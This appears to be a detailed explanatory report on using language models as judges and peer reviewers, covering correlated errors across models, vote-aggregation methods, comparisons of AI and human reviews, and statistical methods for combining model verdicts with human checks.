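The usual explanation for shared errors is shared training data. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors in forecasting 568 events, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests shared training data, preference training and similar architectures as possible reasons, but tests none of them. Such correlations are also hard to interpret, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without having learned anything from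 the same source.

Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with shared training data causing the shared errors, but do not establish that it does. Models with the same architecture often descend from one original model, so they share both training data and design, and a regression cannot separate the two. The effect of accuracy also has other possible explanations. Capable models rule out the implausible options, so when they err, they tend to pick the same tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two accurate models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

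A direct test would be to train several models that differ only in how much training text they share, then measure φ. If φ rose with the overlap, shared data would be a cause. Outsiders cannot run this test on the leading commercial models because the companies that make them do not publish all their training data.

### Disputed answers, simpler tasks and the best member

Some of the shared errors in these studies may be reasonable minority opinions rather than failures of judgement. Of the 51 MNLI problems that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of problems that people disagreed about most. On 22 of the 51, no answer had the support of half the people. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

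Disagreement among people does not fully explain this result. On the 179 problems where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. They were worth even less on RewardBench, where the better answer is less a matter of opinion.

A more serious limitation is that deciding whether one sentence implies another is much simpler than reviewing a paper. However, judges also shared errors on tasks closer to reviewing. More than a quarter of the invalid comments on student programs were missed by all fourteen of Jain's judges. Rao and Callison-Burch had models grade essays, chatbot replies and other writing against rubrics. On all seven sets that used graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For essays by language learners, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, where 0 is chance and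 1 is perfect. Replacing the cheaper judges with stronger models from the same companies did not remove the shared errors.

Some of the difference may also come from different standards rather than mistakes. On six of the seven sets, every language model scored the work lower on average than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the rubrics did not state. None of these tasks tests judges on open-ended criticism, where two reviewers can both be right about different faults.

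Whether a panel looks worthwhile also depends on what it is compared with. The table compares each panel's majority vote with its average and best members. The average for the nine-model panel is calculated from the published error rates.

| Panel and task | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, MNLI | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| 32 models, MNLI | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% |
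| 32 models, SNLI | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| 32 models, AlphaNLI | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% |

In every row the panel beats its average member by between 2 and 6 points, but it clearly beats its best member only once. Someone who knows which judge is best for a task may therefore gain nothing from a panel. However, finding the best judge usually requires testing the judges on labelled work, and the best judge for one task can be the worst for another. For example, Grok 4.6 had the lowest accuracy of the 32 models on MNLI and the highest on AlphaNLI. A panel is useful because it reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge.

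Panels can do slightly better than their best member when the members work from different evidence. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model classified speakers in recordings of city council meetings using three setups, which differed in the examples or the stretch of recording it was given. The setups were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

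### Voting rules that allow for shared errors

A simple majority counts two judges that always agree as two votes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, propose a rule that learns which judges vote together and adjusts for it. Ising models come from physics, where they describe how neighbouring magnetic particles influence one another. Here they describe the probability of each pattern of votes:

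P(votes | true answer) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ wⱼₖvⱼvₖ)

Each vote vⱼ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. hⱼ measures judge j's tendency to vote yes, and wⱼₖ measures how strongly judges j and k tend to vote yes together. The most flexible version fits separate values of h and w for items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no. The rule then compares how probable the observed votes are under each answer.

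This allows the weight given to agreement to vary with the circumstances. Suppose three judges often approve faulty work together because confident language makes each of them more likely to approve, while a fourth tends to object only when something is wrong. If only the fourth objects, a simple majority vote would approve the work three to one. A rule fitted to this pattern might count the three approvals as little more than one vote and reject the work.

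The researchers tested the method with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate.

| Task | Simple majority | Majority weighted by estimated accuracy | Allowing for shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 79% |
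| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Gains of 8 to 10 points over a simple majority are far larger than those Kohli got by reweighting votes. The results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different judges and tasks and Kohli did not test this method. The study with the larger gains also compared its method mainly with other voting rules, not with the best single judge, which usually beat the panel in Kohli's tests.

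Balasubramanian and colleagues, who presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, can fit the model without human labels, but they need the judges' votes on many similar items. They used between 1,000 and 3,000 items for the results in the table. The number of quantities to estimate grows quickly with panel size, from 43 for six judges to 1,057 for 32. A company that screens thousands of summaries could collect enough votes, but an author who shows one manuscript to three chatbots could not.

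Even with many votes, the method works only if faulty work produces a different pattern of votes from sound work. If every judge approves a faulty proof as readily as a correct one, the votes cannot distinguish the two. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore takes a different approach for panels that check factual claims without access to sources. It looks for approvals where the judges are likely to have missed the same error and sends them to be checked against evidence.

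## Scientists compare AI and human reviews of Nature-family papers

A review of a paper is mostly a list of criticisms, but researchers have often checked only whether an AI reviewer reaches the same verdict as the humans. That is a weak test, because human verdicts depend a good deal on who happens to review the paper.

The AI conference NeurIPS has twice sent some submissions to two separate committees to measure how often their decisions agree. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted, compared with 23.5% if they had chosen at random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees in the 2021 repeat reached different decisions on 23.0% of papers, or 16.0% if near misses counted as agreement.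 Random decisions at that year's acceptance rate would have differed on about 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). An AI system that disagreed with a committee on a quarter of the papers would therefore do about as well as a second human committee.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), scientists instead rated individual criticisms from both human and AI reviewers.

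### A rating in three steps

The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the human reviews, and the authors had posted the manuscripts that the human reviewers read. Three AI agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts. They could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the sites that held the published papers and reviews. The researchers prompted them to list at most five major criticisms, most important first, and allowed them to submit an empty review.

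Forty-five scientists who knew the papers' subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They answered up to three questions about each one. Suppose a reviewer objects that a drug trial had too few patients to support its conclusion:

1. Is the criticism correct and clear? If the reviewer misread 400 patients as 40, the rating ends here.
2. Is it significant, marginally significant or not significant? If it is not significant, the rating ends here.
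3. Does the reviewer give enough evidence, such as a calculation of how many patients the trial needed?

To pass all three tests, a criticism had to be correct, fully significant and well supported. The table shows how many of GPT-5.2's criticisms remained after each test, alongside those of the human reviewer the scientists considered best on each paper. Two scientists rated 27 of the papers, and the counts include both sets of ratings.

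| | Best human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1,139 | 442 |
| Correct | 1,066 | 384 |
| Correct and significant | 570 | 260 |
| Correct, significant and well supported | 544 | 259 |

Most of the human reviewer's failures came at the second step, where nearly half of the correct criticisms were not fully significant.

### More important criticisms and more mistakes

The next table averages the results by paper, so that a long review counts no more than a short one. Significance runs from 0 to 2 and covers only correct criticisms.

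| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Well supported, of those that reached step 3 | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human on the combined measure, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models' differences from the best human were too small to rule out chance. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. GPT-5.2 was wrong nearly twice as often, but its correct criticisms mattered more.

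The scientists also compared whole reviews, and here GPT-5.2 did less well. They judged that it matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, and that Claude and Gemini did so on about 30%. This comparison is demanding because the scientists picked the best human reviewer after reading all the reviews. But they could tell which reviews came from AI. Their ratings of significance were also partly subjective. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they chose the same level only 60% of the time.

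### What the five-criticism limit changes

A pass rate favours a reviewer who lists a few well-chosen criticisms. Human reviewers had no limit on how many they could list. They averaged 8.8, and one review contained 72, while the AI reviewers averaged 4.2. The best human made about five criticisms per review that passed all three tests, and GPT-5.2 made two or three.

Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the AI reviewers, and argue that averaging by paper removes the imbalance. Averaging stops long reviews from dominating, but it can't undo the effect of submitting only selected criticisms. Suppose a human makes ten criticisms and five pass, which is a rate of 50%. If the same person had submitted only the five that seemed most important, and four had passed, the rate would have risen to 80% even though the review was less useful.

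One way to test the limit is to raise it. The researchers did this with a newer model, GPT-5.4, on 78 papers:

| Limit | Criticisms per paper | Passed all three tests | Good human criticisms also raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% |

On this evidence, the limit excluded useful criticisms rather than bad ones. But a model rated these criticisms instead of the scientists, and it seems to have been lenient. It passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists passed only 60.0% in the main study. A judge that passes nearly everything may not detect when the extra criticisms are worse.

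Results for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest the opposite. With a limit of five criticisms, 71.5% passed. OpenAIReview, a public service, uses the same model without a limit. It produced 18.6 criticisms per paper, and 57.6% passed. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the limit may not be the cause. Scientists have not yet rated longer AI reviews, so GPT-5.2's 60% applies to a shortlist of criticisms and may not hold for a full review.

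### A second AI or a second human

The AI reviewers repeated one another much more than the humans did. The researchers paired every criticism with every criticism of the same paper by another reviewer, and had GPT-5.4 decide whether both made the same objection to the same part of the paper. This was true of 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1% of pairs from two humans. (The detailed results give 20.9% and 3.4%.)

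The human rate is uncertain. In a test on 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3.2% of the unrelated pairs, which is as high as the human rate itself. The researchers corrected for this error with the Rogan–Gladen formula, but the true human rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 7.7%.

The length of the reviews also exaggerates the contrast. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share two, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 12.5%. If they make nine each and still share two, the rate is 2 in 81, or 2.5%. The detailed results imply about 900 matching pairs among the AI reviewers and 680 among the humans, a ratio far below seven to one.

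A second human raised 25.8% of the first human's criticisms, and a single AI reviewer raised 27.1%, so an AI reviewer overlapped with a human about as much as another human did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46.3%. If each had independently raised 27%, three would have raised 61% (1 − 0.73³) and two would have raised 47%. The three were therefore equivalent to about two independent reviewers, a better ratio than the large voting panels achieved. Some of the shortfall from 61% may come from criticisms that only the first human would have made.

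Kim and colleagues also simulated panels of three for the 53 papers with complete data.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by only one reviewer | Raised by only one reviewer and passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 human, 2 AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

An editor with one human review and one AI review would gain slightly more from a second human (3.9) than from a second AI (3.5), though a difference that small could be chance. An editor with two AI reviews would clearly gain more from a human than from a third AI, which would leave the panel with only 1.8.

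The last column leaves out every fault that more than one reviewer noticed, and those may be the most important ones. If we count each shared point once and assume that two or three reviewers made it, three AIs would supply roughly four distinct useful criticisms per paper and three humans roughly seven. The AI panel still does worse, but part of the gap comes from the five-criticism limit.

When another model, GPT-5.4, removed the criticisms it considered weak from the reviews, it also removed about half of the three-human panel's useful and unique criticisms, which fell from 3.9 to 1.9.

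Human reviewers had not raised 26.0% of the AI reviewers' criticisms. Of these, 81.8% were correct and 48.1% passed all three tests, compared with 84.4% and 54.8% of the criticisms that a human had also raised. Most of the criticisms raised only by AI therefore identified real faults that the humans had missed or left out, though these tended to be less important.

Other studies also find that AI reviews resemble one another. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared the wording and meaning of reviews of 60 ICLR papers. AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human ones, and the gap was wider for weaknesses and questions alone. Stock questions may partly explain this. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while none of the phrases common in human reviews reached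 even 1%.

Human reviewers' concerns overlap more at some venues than at others. Fichtl and colleagues found that a human reviewer raised 27% of the other reviewers' concerns at ICLR but only 14% at *Nature Communications*. Editors of a broad journal may deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise, which would make a second human reviewer especially valuable there.

### Misplaced standards and missed passages

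The scientists left 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most common complaint, made in 54 of them, was that the reviewer did not know what was normal in the subfield. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis, which was a valid criticism by general standards of open science. The scientist who commented agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the particle physics laboratory, keeps them internally and does not expect authors to release them, so the criticism was irrelevant to this paper.

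Another 46 comments concerned demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Such demands inflate small issues. An editor outside the field would find this harder to spot than an invented issue, because checking the manuscript would confirm that the small issue exists.

In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that the paper contained something the AI reviewer had listed as missing. For example, a review by Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript included an equation and several lines of explanation correcting for it. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the way agents handle long material. When an agent has read more than it can hold, it summarises the earlier text and can lose details. They did not test this explanation. Gemini could hold about five times as much text as Claude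 but was not correct more often, so capacity alone is unlikely to explain the errors.

Scientists most often praised the AI reviews for statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments), followed by reading the authors' code (28). When reviewing a paper on simulating electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 found that an equation seemed to describe a different calculation from the algorithm and code. The scientist assessing the review was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long. These counts cover only comments on AI reviews, so they don't show how often human reviewers have the same strengths and weaknesses.

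### Severe critics and lenient scorers

These AI reviewers look severe, whereas the models that scored conference papers mostly looked lenient. The difference comes largely from what people asked them to do. A reviewer can list criticisms without deciding how much they count against the paper, but has to decide that to give a score. The same model can therefore raise many criticisms and still score leniently. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for humans, but gave the papers higher scores than the humans did.

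Asking AI reviewers for problems also makes them unlikely to report none. The prompt in the *Nature* study allowed them to do so, but every review they wrote contained at least two criticisms. Many of these were fair, since the manuscripts had not yet been revised.

Models asked for a recommendation can also be severe. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) gave four current models 200 articles that leading journals had already published. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection. The rate depended heavily on the model, ranging from 17.5% to 100%. A model that demands major changes to every paper can't help an editor identify the papers that need them. Severity also didn't guarantee that the models would notice serious faults. When Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of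 them.

Published papers cannot show whether an AI reviewer would reject bad work. They all count as good work, so they can be used to measure how often a judge wrongly objects, but not its catch rate or d′. Hamroun's planted flaws partly fill this gap, but a reviewer can notice a flaw without recommending rejection because of it. A proper test would also need manuscripts the same journals rejected, along with their reviews, which journals seldom release.

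### What AAAI-26 participants liked

The pilot at AAAI-26 covered submissions of every quality, because every paper in the full review phase received an AI review. It can't settle the question of rejection either, because the AI reviews contained no recommendation. But it collected the opinions of people who had read AI and human reviews in a real conference.

The system ran on GPT-5 and worked in five stages, from story to significance, with the findings of each stage passed to the next. Biswas and colleagues gave it a text version of each paper as well as the PDF, because it misread equations and tables when given only the PDF. A second model checked the reviews for problems such as biased language or clues to the authors' identity, and the organisers read the reviews it flagged.

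Authors, reviewers and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires. In each, they rated statements about one review from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine statements. The table gives the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Quality of the review | Average difference, AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | 0.67 better |
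| Raised points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggested useful improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggested useful improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Was thorough | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Made technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Readers thus thought the AI reviews found more errors but also made more. Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and committee members, 49.4% thought the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

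These answers are better evidence of what people liked than of what was correct. Participation was voluntary, only 2,009 responses concerned AI reviews, and everyone knew which reviews came from AI. Human reviews also carried scores that could lead to a paper's rejection, which gave authors a reason to resent them but not the AI reviews. Authors did prefer the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and committee members did. They also supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so the overall averages compare different mixes of people.

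Authors may find thorough AI reviews less welcome when they have to respond to every point. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the biologist Heng Li (2026) points out that journals usually require a point-by-point response, but AAAI-26 did not require one to the AI review. Li has seen an AI-generated review with more than 30 points, and argues that no study has yet tested how such reviews affect an ordinary review cycle.

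### What the AI reviewers got right

To measure detection directly, Biswas and colleagues used a model to insert 783 weaknesses into 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Type of weakness | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
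| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system was worst at judging significance, which includes how a paper compares with earlier work. Survey respondents' most frequent written complaint was also about its poor judgement of novelty and importance. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of the weaknesses in significance, but the system left some of them out of its final review.

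Some of the misses were probably reasonable. Two people checked 35 of the planted weaknesses and agreed that only 22 were errors a review ought to mention. The benchmark also did not count false criticisms, so a system could have improved its result by objecting to more things. The organisers did check the 1,356 citations in 100 reviews, and found that none referred to a non-existent work and only one named the wrong venue.

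A more recent comparison suggests that AI reviewers may now make fewer mistakes than good human ones. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared human and Claude Opus 4.8 reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays academics well for careful, constructive reviews. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. In the *Nature* study, the older models made more mistakes than the best human. The newer model may explain the reversal, but the papers and the instructions to reviewers also differed.

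King and Worthington also report that GPT-5.5, acting as judge, ranked the AI reviews above the human ones in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the review. Former journal editors who compared a sample also preferred the AI reviews. Li objects that a model judge may have the same preferences as the model that wrote the reviews, and that editors who have not studied a paper closely can't assess the scientific depth of its reviews. Both objections apply more to the preferences than to the count of incorrect claims. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI reviews produced better papers.

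## How much human checking is still needed

Even if AI reviewers now make fewer mistakes than good human reviewers, human verdicts are still needed to confirm this for each new model and each new kind of work. A few hundred verdicts may be enough to estimate what share of the work is faulty. Finding the faulty pieces can take far more, because a person has to look at each one that the AI reviewers missed.

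### Correcting an average with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap verdicts with a few trusted ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it to work with any machine-learning system, however inaccurate. For a model judge, the steps are:

1. The judge scores every item.
2. People score a random sample of the items.
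3. The difference between the judge's scores and the human scores on that sample, averaged, estimates the judge's error.
4. Subtracting this error from the judge's average on the remaining items gives the corrected average.

As a formula, with n items in the human sample and N others,

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(other items) − (1/n) Σ (f(sampled items) − Y)

where f is the judge's score and Y is the human score.

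Suppose a company wants to know what share of its help pages are accurate. People check 200 random pages and approve 160, while the judge approves 178 of the same pages. The judge's approval rate is therefore too high by (178 − 160)/200, or 9 percentage points. If the judge approves 90% of the other 10,000 pages, the corrected estimate is 90 − 9 = 81%.

The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

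1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

If the judge wrongly approved 22 of the sampled pages and wrongly rejected 4, the margin is 4.9 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would have given an estimate of 80% with a margin of 5.5 points, so the judge's 10,000 extra verdicts narrowed the margin only slightly. The correction that Jain's team fitted to the student feedback assumed a judge's error rates would stay the same on new work. Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption because people label a sample of the new work.

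A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they follow the human scores poorly. With many judge verdicts, this version saves a share of the human labels equal to about ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. The judge of the help pages has a ρ² of 0.30, so it would save about 30% of the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the method on comparisons between translation systems. The 95% confidence intervals from a model judge alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

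The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that statistical tests on raw judge scores too often detect differences that don't exist. For many numerical measures of agreement, this risk was greatest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks like a real difference. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use.

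### Why a judge may save at most half the labels

People most need help evaluating the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that in this situation no correction can save more than half of the human labels. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The judge and the human each mark an answer as right or wrong, and the human is always correct.
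- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The method must be unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average.
- The judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are.

Under these assumptions, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. A study that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge needs at least 1,000 × (1 − ρ²) with one, so it still needs at least 500.

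A judge that meets the last assumption is no more accurate than one that approves every answer. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that approves everything is also correct 90% of the time, though its verdicts give no information about which answers are right. A judge that meets the assumption therefore makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers.

Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. How much the judge helps depends on which mistakes it makes:

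| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong rejections | 0.44 | 556 |
| 50 wrong rejections and 50 wrong approvals | 0.20 | 802 |
| 100 wrong approvals (it approves everything) | 0 | 1,000 |

All three judges are 90% accurate, but the lenient ones save fewer human labels. The typical judge of student feedback meets the theorem's condition, since its verdicts were about 91% accurate and 92.5% of the comments were valid. Its published error rates give a ρ² of 0.06, so it would reduce the number of human labels needed from 1,000 to about 940. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge in that study, would save about as many.

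Agreement is also a poor guide to whether a judge ranks models correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can still score one model 5 points too high and another 5 points too low, so it could rank them in the wrong order even if the true gap was almost 10 points.

The researchers also calculated the greatest possible saving for real judges on two tests, a set of multiple-choice questions and a set of chatbot conversations that experts had compared. The saving was below half, and often far below it, particularly on the multiple-choice questions. The only exception was when the best models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict increased the saving somewhat, but it stayed below half when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

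The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when the judge is much better than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the largest possible saving in human labels rises from 50% to 75%. For the code judges that Farrag tested, at their published error rates and with 7.5% of programs buggy, ρ² would be about 0.65, and the number of human labels needed would fall from 1,000 to about 350. Choosing what to label by a better method than simple random sampling can also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that sampling separately from different groups of questions rarely beat the limit by much.

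A correction based on human labels also assumes that those labels are always correct. Two committees at the same conference disagreed about nearly a quarter of the papers, so a correction based on one committee's decisions would reproduce that committee's taste as well as its expertise.

### Choosing what people check

A random sample is good for estimating a fault rate but inefficient for finding faults. An alternative is to check the items on which judges disagree. Suppose a panel of judges reads 1,000 reports, 84 of them faulty, and people have time to check 200. Every judge approves 800 of the reports, 24 of which are faulty. At least one judge objects to each of the other 200, 60 of which are faulty.

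| Reports that people check | Faults found on average | Unanimous approvals checked |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 17 | 160 |
| All 200 with an objection | 60 | 0 |
| 100 with an objection and 100 unanimous approvals | 33 | 100 |

Checking only the reports with an objection finds the most faults, but it cannot find the 24 that all the judges missed. Such errors were common among the judges of student feedback and in Kohli's nine-model panel. A person who reviewed only disagreements would see none of these shared errors and might conclude that the panel worked well.

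With the mixed sample, people find fewer faults but can estimate the total. They checked one in two of the reports with an objection, so each fault there counts twice. They checked one in eight of the unanimous approvals, so each fault there counts eight times. The estimated total is 30 × 2 + 3 × 8 = 84 faults.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a chance of a human check that rises with the uncertainty about what a person would say. The chance never falls to zero, so people may still check an item that every judge confidently approves. In a test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow its estimate to a range of 10 points, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.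 Its confidence intervals also stay reliable if users stop checking as soon as the estimate is precise enough, which ordinary intervals do not.

### Escalating when a judge is unsure

Another approach is to accept a judge's verdict when its confidence is high and pass the other cases to a better judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for models that choose the better of two answers. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one takes over if the first model's confidence is too low. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. A user could send those cases to people.

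Deciding how much confidence to require is the hard part. For each judge, the system starts with a very high requirement and lowers it step by step, using a few hundred comparisons that people have labelled. Suppose a user will accept a judge that disagrees with people on up to 15% of verdicts. At one setting, the judge is confident enough on 200 comparisons and disagrees with people on 16 of them, or 8%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 11%, so the system can lower the requirement further. It stops before this upper estimate passes 15%.

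Models were poor at reporting their own confidence. GPT-4 Turbo overestimated how often people would agree with it, both when it stated its confidence and when the researchers read the probability from the model. Jung and colleagues got better results by prompting the judge five times, each time with different examples of human choices, and averaging the probabilities. This cut the typical gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 points to 10 on one test.

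The system judged 63.2% of comparisons from real chatbot conversations and left the rest undecided when the target was 85% agreement with people. It met that target in 91% of 1,000 trials with different random samples. GPT-4, which had to judge every comparison, agreed with people only 78.5% of the time. People also disagreed with one another more about the comparisons the system left undecided, so its uncertainty partly reflected differences of opinion among people.

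The guarantee covers overall agreement, which is less useful when faults are rare. Few of the comments on student programs were invalid, so a judge that confidently approved them all would easily meet an 85% target without catching any faults or sending anything to a person. Confidence also doesn't show which verdicts a person should check when it is the same for right and wrong verdicts, as it was for Qwen3-Next-80B on restaurant recommendations. Dorner and colleagues add that leaving items undecided can distort comparisons between models if the judge does so more often for one model's work.

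### Sampling unanimous approvals

Neither disagreement nor low confidence will reveal an error that every judge makes confidently. People can estimate how common these errors are by checking a random sample of unanimous approvals. If a share p of the approvals are faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

If n checks find no faults, one can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three).

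| Unanimous approvals checked, all sound | Upper limit on the fault rate | Most faults likely among 10,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

A few dozen checks that find no faults give only weak reassurance. If people find one fault in n checks, the upper limit on the fault rate rises to about 4.7/n. The number of checks needed depends on the limit someone wants and hardly at all on how much work the panel has approved, so a company that processes millions of items needs to check only a relatively small share of them.

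The rule assumes that people notice every fault in the items they check. Reviewers for the *BMJ* found only about a third of the major errors planted in papers. If a checker notices a share c of the faulty items, the limit becomes 3/(n × c). With c at one third, the limit after 100 checks that found no faults would be 9% instead of 3%. Checking fewer items thoroughly may therefore be more useful than checking many quickly.

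Sampling also leaves most of the shared errors uncorrected. It is useful because it can reveal that the panel has a blind spot. People can then read more of the work or give the judges evidence they lacked, such as test results or cited papers.

### Human reviewers who use AI

These methods need human verdicts formed independently of the judge's. A reviewer who has read an AI's review may miss the same problems the AI missed, and agreement between them would then be weak evidence that the work is sound.

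In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three AI conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and counted a review as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. By this measure, more than a quarter of the reviews at the latest ICLR in their data were AI-assisted.

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than unassisted ones, mainly to weak papers. Among papers that another human reviewer had scored 3 or lower out of 10, the difference was about 0.4 to 0.5 points. It almost disappeared for good papers. The average difference was larger for AI-assisted papers, mostly because more of them were weak.

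To rule out differences between papers, the researchers compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper. Across 10,945 papers with both kinds, the AI-assisted reviews gave scores about a quarter of a point higher. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) had earlier found a similarly modest difference. When an AI-assisted and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

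Reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been busier, less expert or more generous to begin with. Comparing reviews of the same paper cannot rule out these differences. The detector also measures only wording, so it would count a reviewer who used AI just to polish a finished review and miss one who adopted an AI's verdict but wrote the review themselves. These studies therefore show that AI-assisted reviews are more lenient, but not that using AI caused the leniency.

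Reviewers evidently didn't just submit what a model gave them. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews of ICLR 2025 papers, it scored nearly all of them 6 or 7. For papers written without AI assistance, its scores averaged 1.6 points above the human ones, a much larger gap than for AI-assisted reviews. Senior reviewers were slightly more likely to recommend accepting a paper when their own reports were AI-assisted, even after the researchers adjusted for the paper's scores. But GPT-4o, given the same reviews, accepted only 19.1% of papers, while the conference accepted 46.5%, so copying the model's decisions would have made the senior reviewers harsher.

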